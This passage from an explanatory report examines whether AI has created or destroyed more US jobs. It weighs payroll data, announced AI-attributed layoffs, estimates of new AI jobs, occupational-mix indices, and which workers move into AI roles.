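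PwC has sorted jobs in this way. It calls a job "professionalised" if AI does the basic work and leaves people the expert tasks, and "democratised" if AI does the complex work. Professionalised jobs make up 22% of advertised jobs and democratised jobs 52%. Since 2021, pay has grown 42% faster in professionalised jobs than in democratised ones, though this seems to be a global figure. For example, if pay in democratised jobs had risen by 20%, pay in professionalised jobs would have risen by about 28%.

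The pay result fits the expertise model, but the number of these jobs has also grown twice as fast, while the model predicts slower growth. Demand for expert work may have grown enough for other reasons to outweigh the shortage of qualified people. PwC also counts job advertisements, while Autor and Thompson count workers, and a job that is hard to fill may need more advertising.

In ADP's data, the exposed occupations have lost young workers, as the model would predict if AI took the easy tasks, but pay has not risen to match. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be taking easy tasks in some occupations and hard ones in others, so the effects on average pay cancel out. They also suggest that pay may be slow to adjust, which would fit Autor and Thompson's evidence because that evidence covers almost 40 years.

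Any delayed effect on pay should appear first in starting salaries, because a company can adjust what it offers new recruits without changing anyone else's pay. By June 2026, young recruits' starting pay in ADP's data still had no clear relationship with AI exposure.

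## Do the new jobs make up for the lost ones?

Nobody knows yet whether the new jobs make up for the lost ones. The jobs researchers trace to AI outnumber the layoffs companies blame on it by at least four to one. But employers often cut jobs by leaving them unfilled, and nobody has a good count of those cuts. Unemployment is low enough to rule out mass job losses but not a modest net loss. The evidence is clearer that the people losing work are often not the ones getting the new jobs.

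### What the national totals show

In November 2026, American payrolls shrank by 6,000 and the unemployment rate fell to 4.0%. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) quotes two economists on the report. Carl Weinberg called it "awesomely strong" and thinks employers can't add many jobs because most people who want one already have one. Heather Long called it "shockingly weak" and says companies are neither hiring nor firing much.

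Unemployment could fall while jobs disappeared because people left the workforce, which shrank by 178,000 in a month and by a million in a year. The number of unemployed people fell by about 900,000 over the same year, so the number with jobs hardly changed. Payrolls, measured in a separate survey of employers, grew by about 800,000 in the 12 months before November. The two surveys cover different workers, and yearly comparisons in the household survey are rough because officials update its population estimates every January.

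The monthly payroll figures are too imprecise to show an effect of AI. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), a monthly change must reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant, so the survey can't reliably distinguish November's fall of 6,000 from the gain of 90,000 that forecasters expected. The Bureau first estimated September's gain at 29,000, then revised it to 60,000 and now to 3,000, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026). If AI were reducing employment by 20,000 jobs a month, the effect would not be detectable in these totals.

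Many things besides AI change the total number of jobs. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs in November and government lost 12,000, and AI is an unlikely cause of either loss. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) points to high interest rates and inflation. AI both adds and removes jobs, and manufacturing gained 13,000 in November partly because of AI investment.

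If Weinberg is right that few people are available for work, total employment would be an even poorer measure of AI's effects. Data center builders would hire electricians mainly away from other employers, and other companies would want the clerks a bank no longer needed. AI could then change a great many jobs without changing total employment much.

### A million jobs against 200,000 layoffs

The Economist concludes that AI has created far more jobs than it has eliminated. It estimates that AI has created roughly one million jobs, compared with about 200,000 layoffs attributed to AI since mid-2023. But most of the million is the gap between the actual number of jobs and a trend, and the 200,000 includes only announced cuts.

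A fairer comparison would measure the losses against a trend too. The Economist reports that since January 2023 employment has fallen by about 10% among customer service workers and about 15% among secretaries and administrative assistants. A hypothetical occupation that lost 10% of its 3 million workers while national employment grew by 2.5% would be 375,000 jobs below trend, more than all the layoffs blamed on AI.

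That wouldn't measure AI's effect either, because clerical jobs were disappearing long before chatbots, as the number of bookkeepers shows, and companies also move customer service abroad. The job gains don't measure AI's effect for the same reason: they may have other causes. The Economist says its million new jobs appear more than enough to offset weaker hiring in back-office jobs, but it doesn't estimate how many jobs the weaker hiring has cost.

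### How many layoffs does AI cause?

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI over 42 months. American employers lay off about 1.7 million people in a typical month, or roughly 71 million over that time, so these were about 0.3% of the total.

The other main count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs and tallies the cuts that employers announce. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, gives its latest AI figures:

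| Period | Announced cuts blamed on AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |
| November 2026 alone | 20,992 | 28% |
| 2023 to November 2026 | 214,218 | – |

The 2025 figures are from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025). The share of job cuts that employers blamed on AI has quadrupled in a year, although they announced 41% fewer cuts in total. Either AI is replacing more people or employers have become more willing to say so, and we can't tell which from the count.

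The share is also hard to apply to the whole economy. Challenger recorded about 690,000 announced cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, while employers probably laid off around 19 million people. If the companies in its count were the only ones cutting jobs because of AI, AI caused 0.8% of all layoffs. If AI caused the same share of layoffs at other companies, the figure is 21%. The true figure is probably much closer to 0.8%, because many layoffs happen in restaurants, on building sites and in other workplaces where AI does little of the work.

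The monthly figures vary widely. Employers attributed a record 38,579 cuts to AI in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. Lichtenberg wrote in early December that the layoff count had gone flat, but the latest Challenger figure in the article was October's. A few large companies can change a month's total. In November, consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts, the sector's highest monthly total since at least 2012, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. That month Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Because such announcements are plans, many of the jobs they cover may still exist for years.

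### Why employers' reasons are unreliable

A company that hired too many people during the pandemic can present a layoff as progress by attributing it to AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has accused technology companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs, according to a news report that SIEPR cites. But Altman has a reason to play down the jobs that OpenAI's products eliminate.

Other companies cut staff to pay for AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said in April that the money for jobs is going to AI, whether or not AI is replacing the jobs themselves. If a software company lays off 500 people to buy computing power, AI is a cause of the layoffs even if it does none of their work. The company may hire again when it has the money, which would be less likely if AI had taken over the tasks.

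Employers can also hide AI's role. In the first 11 months of 2025, they blamed restructuring for 128,255 cuts, more than twice as many as they blamed on AI. A company that reorganizes its claims department around an AI system could truthfully give either reason. The mix of employers that mention AI has changed lately. Challenger said that in November consumer products makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, mentioned AI and linked it to long-term plans, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Specific plans are more believable than a general reference to AI, but they still come from the employer.

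### The people never hired

Layoff counts leave out people whom companies would have hired without AI. If 300 of a call center's 1,000 agents leave every year and it stops replacing them for four months, it will have 100 fewer agents without laying anyone off. Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI fell this way, through reduced hiring.

Low hiring doesn't always mean that jobs are disappearing. The Economist reports that hiring in professional and business services is about 10% below its 2015–19 average. Yet the sector added 269,000 jobs between October 2025 and October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Both can happen if fewer people leave their jobs, because employers then need fewer recruits to grow.

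### The balance sheet

The table combines the available estimates. The figures for job gains come from the estimates of AI jobs discussed earlier, by Georgetown researchers, the economist Gad Levanon and Goldman Sachs. A blank means nobody has a usable national estimate.

| Gains and losses from AI | Jobs |
|---|---|
| **Gains** | |
| People who develop AI systems, or all professional jobs that would not exist without AI | 519,000, or about 1 million |
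| Data center construction above trend | 319,000 |
| Extra work because AI makes a service cheaper | |
| Full-time equivalent of new tasks in existing jobs | |
| **Losses** | |
| Layoffs that companies blame on AI | 208,000 |
| Layoffs caused by AI but blamed on something else | |
| Jobs left unfilled because of AI | |
| Jobs lost at competitors of firms that use AI | |
| Freelance work that AI replaced | |
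| **Corrections** | |
| AI jobs that would have existed in another form | |
| Layoffs wrongly blamed on AI | |

The lines with numbers add up to a net gain of between 630,000 and 1.1 million jobs. For AI to have eliminated more jobs than it added, the blank lines would have to add up to a net loss larger than that. A loss of that size would be only 0.4% to 0.7% of total employment, which is about 164 million people. Spread over the four years since ChatGPT appeared, it would be 13,000 to 23,000 jobs a month, too few for the monthly payroll survey to detect.

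The effects missing from these counts could plausibly be that large. Companies seldom announce that they are leaving vacancies unfilled, and many AI engineers would otherwise have been software engineers. But extra demand for cheaper services could also be large, and it would add jobs.

Goldman Sachs has used a model to estimate part of the net effect. As of June 2026, its economists thought AI was reducing employment by a net total of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects, and that data center construction was adding about 9,000 a month. If the first figure leaves out construction, the two almost cancel out. Both estimates have wide margins of error, and construction jobs end when the building is finished, while jobs that AI takes over may not come back.

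### Is the mix of occupations changing faster?

If AI were removing some kinds of work and creating others on a large scale, the mix of occupations should change quickly. The Budget Lab at Yale and the Brookings Institution measured how quickly it has, using the Current Population Survey. Their index shows the smallest share of workers who would have to change occupation to bring back an earlier mix:

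dissimilarity = ½ × the sum of the changes in each occupation's share of workers, ignoring plus and minus signs

Suppose 30% of workers are clerks, 20% are engineers and 50% are nurses, and the shares later become 27%, 22% and 51%. The changes are 3, 2 and 1 percentage points, which add up to 6. The index is half that sum, or 3%, because every worker who moves changes two shares. Moving three of every hundred workers back into clerical work would restore the old mix.

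Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* reports that the occupational mix changed slightly faster in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release than in the comparable early periods of computers and the internet. But the change had sped up before ChatGPT appeared, so AI may not be the main reason. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low AI exposure hardly changed, and exposure didn't rise among the unemployed. SIEPR found something similar with more recent data. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed.

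Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that, as of June 2026, the Yale team's updated analysis still found the occupational mix changing much as it did when earlier technologies spread, though somewhat more sharply at first. The analysis also found no visible connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment.

The index would show a large upheaval but might miss a small one, according to the Brookings article. It also misses some changes that matter for new work in particular. If a company replaces ten programmers with ten AI engineers, the index doesn't change, because the survey puts both in the same category. It also doesn't change when employers hire fewer people in their twenties and keep more people in their forties in the same occupation. And if every occupation shrank by 5%, the index wouldn't change, because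 each occupation's share of total employment would stay the same.

Friedman argues in *ai and jobs*, a personal blog, that AI has already changed work and that tools like this index can't detect the change. That is a fair criticism of the index as a measure of tasks, but it doesn't show that the undetected changes are large. Steady employment shares are still good evidence that AI has not yet eliminated whole occupations.

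### Occupations moving up and down

The mix of occupations has been fairly stable, but some have grown or shrunk a lot. The number of paralegals and market research analysts has grown faster than total national employment, while the number of customer service workers and secretaries has fallen.

The percentages are a poor guide to the number of jobs because the United States has far more secretaries than paralegals. If there were 1,000 secretaries for every 100 paralegals, an 11% rise in paralegals would add 11 jobs, while a 15% fall in secretaries would remove 150. Many occupations would have to grow, or a few would have to grow very fast, to make up for the loss.

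In projections summarized by The Economist, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects office and administrative support occupations to lose 752,000 jobs by 2035, or around 75,000 a year. It expects utilities to grow faster than any other large sector, and professional services to grow quickly because of demand for AI systems and consulting. These projections are not evidence of what AI has already done.

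Goldman Sachs thinks AI could displace one in 11 workers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). That would be about 15 million people at today's level of employment, though many would find other jobs. The bank's economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns. Goldman expects the current market, with little hiring and little firing, to last another year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). If Briggs is right, low layoff counts while the economy is growing may understate how many jobs companies already think they could do without.

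New work can also take a long time to appear. The Economist notes that more than six million Americans work in computer-related occupations that didn't exist before computers, but those jobs built up over decades. People whose jobs disappear in the meantime have to find other work.

### Who gets the new work?

Revelio Labs' *AI Prompts a Rise in Career Changes* (2026) tracks people who move from one kind of job to another. Three of the five jobs with the fastest-growing inflow of career changers are tied to AI: AI project coordinator, AI engineer and data center technician. Career changers who become AI project coordinators or AI engineers most often come from academic research and data analysis, followed closely by manufacturing engineering. Some were consultants or marketers.

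Demand for workers in several of these starting occupations is falling. Between 2023 and 2025, job postings changed as follows:

| Role | Change in postings |
|---|---|
| AI project coordinators and AI engineers | +33% |
| Data center technicians | +28% |
| Academic researchers | −8% |
| Data analysts | −15% |
| Research scientists | −25% |

Some workers are moving from shrinking fields into growing ones, as optimists would hope. These moves also make it harder to compare jobs gained with jobs lost. A data analyst who resigns to become an AI engineer adds one to the count of AI jobs. If the old employer doesn't replace the analyst, a job has disappeared without a layoff.

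Revelio Labs concludes that workers are moving within the labor force and that AI is not pushing them out. Its data can't show that, because a study of people who changed jobs leaves out anyone who lost a job and didn't find another. Revelio also doesn't list customer service workers or secretaries, whose numbers have fallen most, among the main sources of AI workers.

Companies seldom retrain their own staff for AI roles. About 18% of career changes into AI roles happen within the same company, compared with 28% of all career changes. So a firm that hires AI engineers instead of analysts usually recruits the engineers from outside.

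Men get most of the new jobs. According to Axios, they made up 74% of hires into AI roles in 2025 and 82% of hires as "members of technical staff". In other occupations, half of new hires were women. Most secretaries are women, so the decline in clerical work and the growth in AI jobs both shift work from women to men. Data annotation employs about as many women as men, but it is the worst paid of these jobs.

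The two groups also differ in education. People commonly enter AI engineering from occupations that usually require a degree. Most data center construction jobs don't require a degree, but an electrician's apprenticeship takes years, and a 55-year-old secretary is unlikely to start one.

Young people have trouble getting a first job in occupations exposed to AI, while older people have more trouble after losing one. Goldman Sachs finds that displaced workers aged 35 and over are hurt most, with job searches lengthening by about five weeks (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

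New jobs may also be far from the people who lost theirs. One AI data center is going up in St. Francisville, Louisiana, a small town where few laid-off office workers live, and an insurance clerk in Ohio can't easily take a construction job there. Earlier kinds of new work clustered in cities with many graduates, such as Washington and San Francisco. In November 2026, employers announced 15,790 job cuts in Ohio, more than in any other state, but that total includes cuts made for any reason, so it doesn't show where AI is eliminating jobs.
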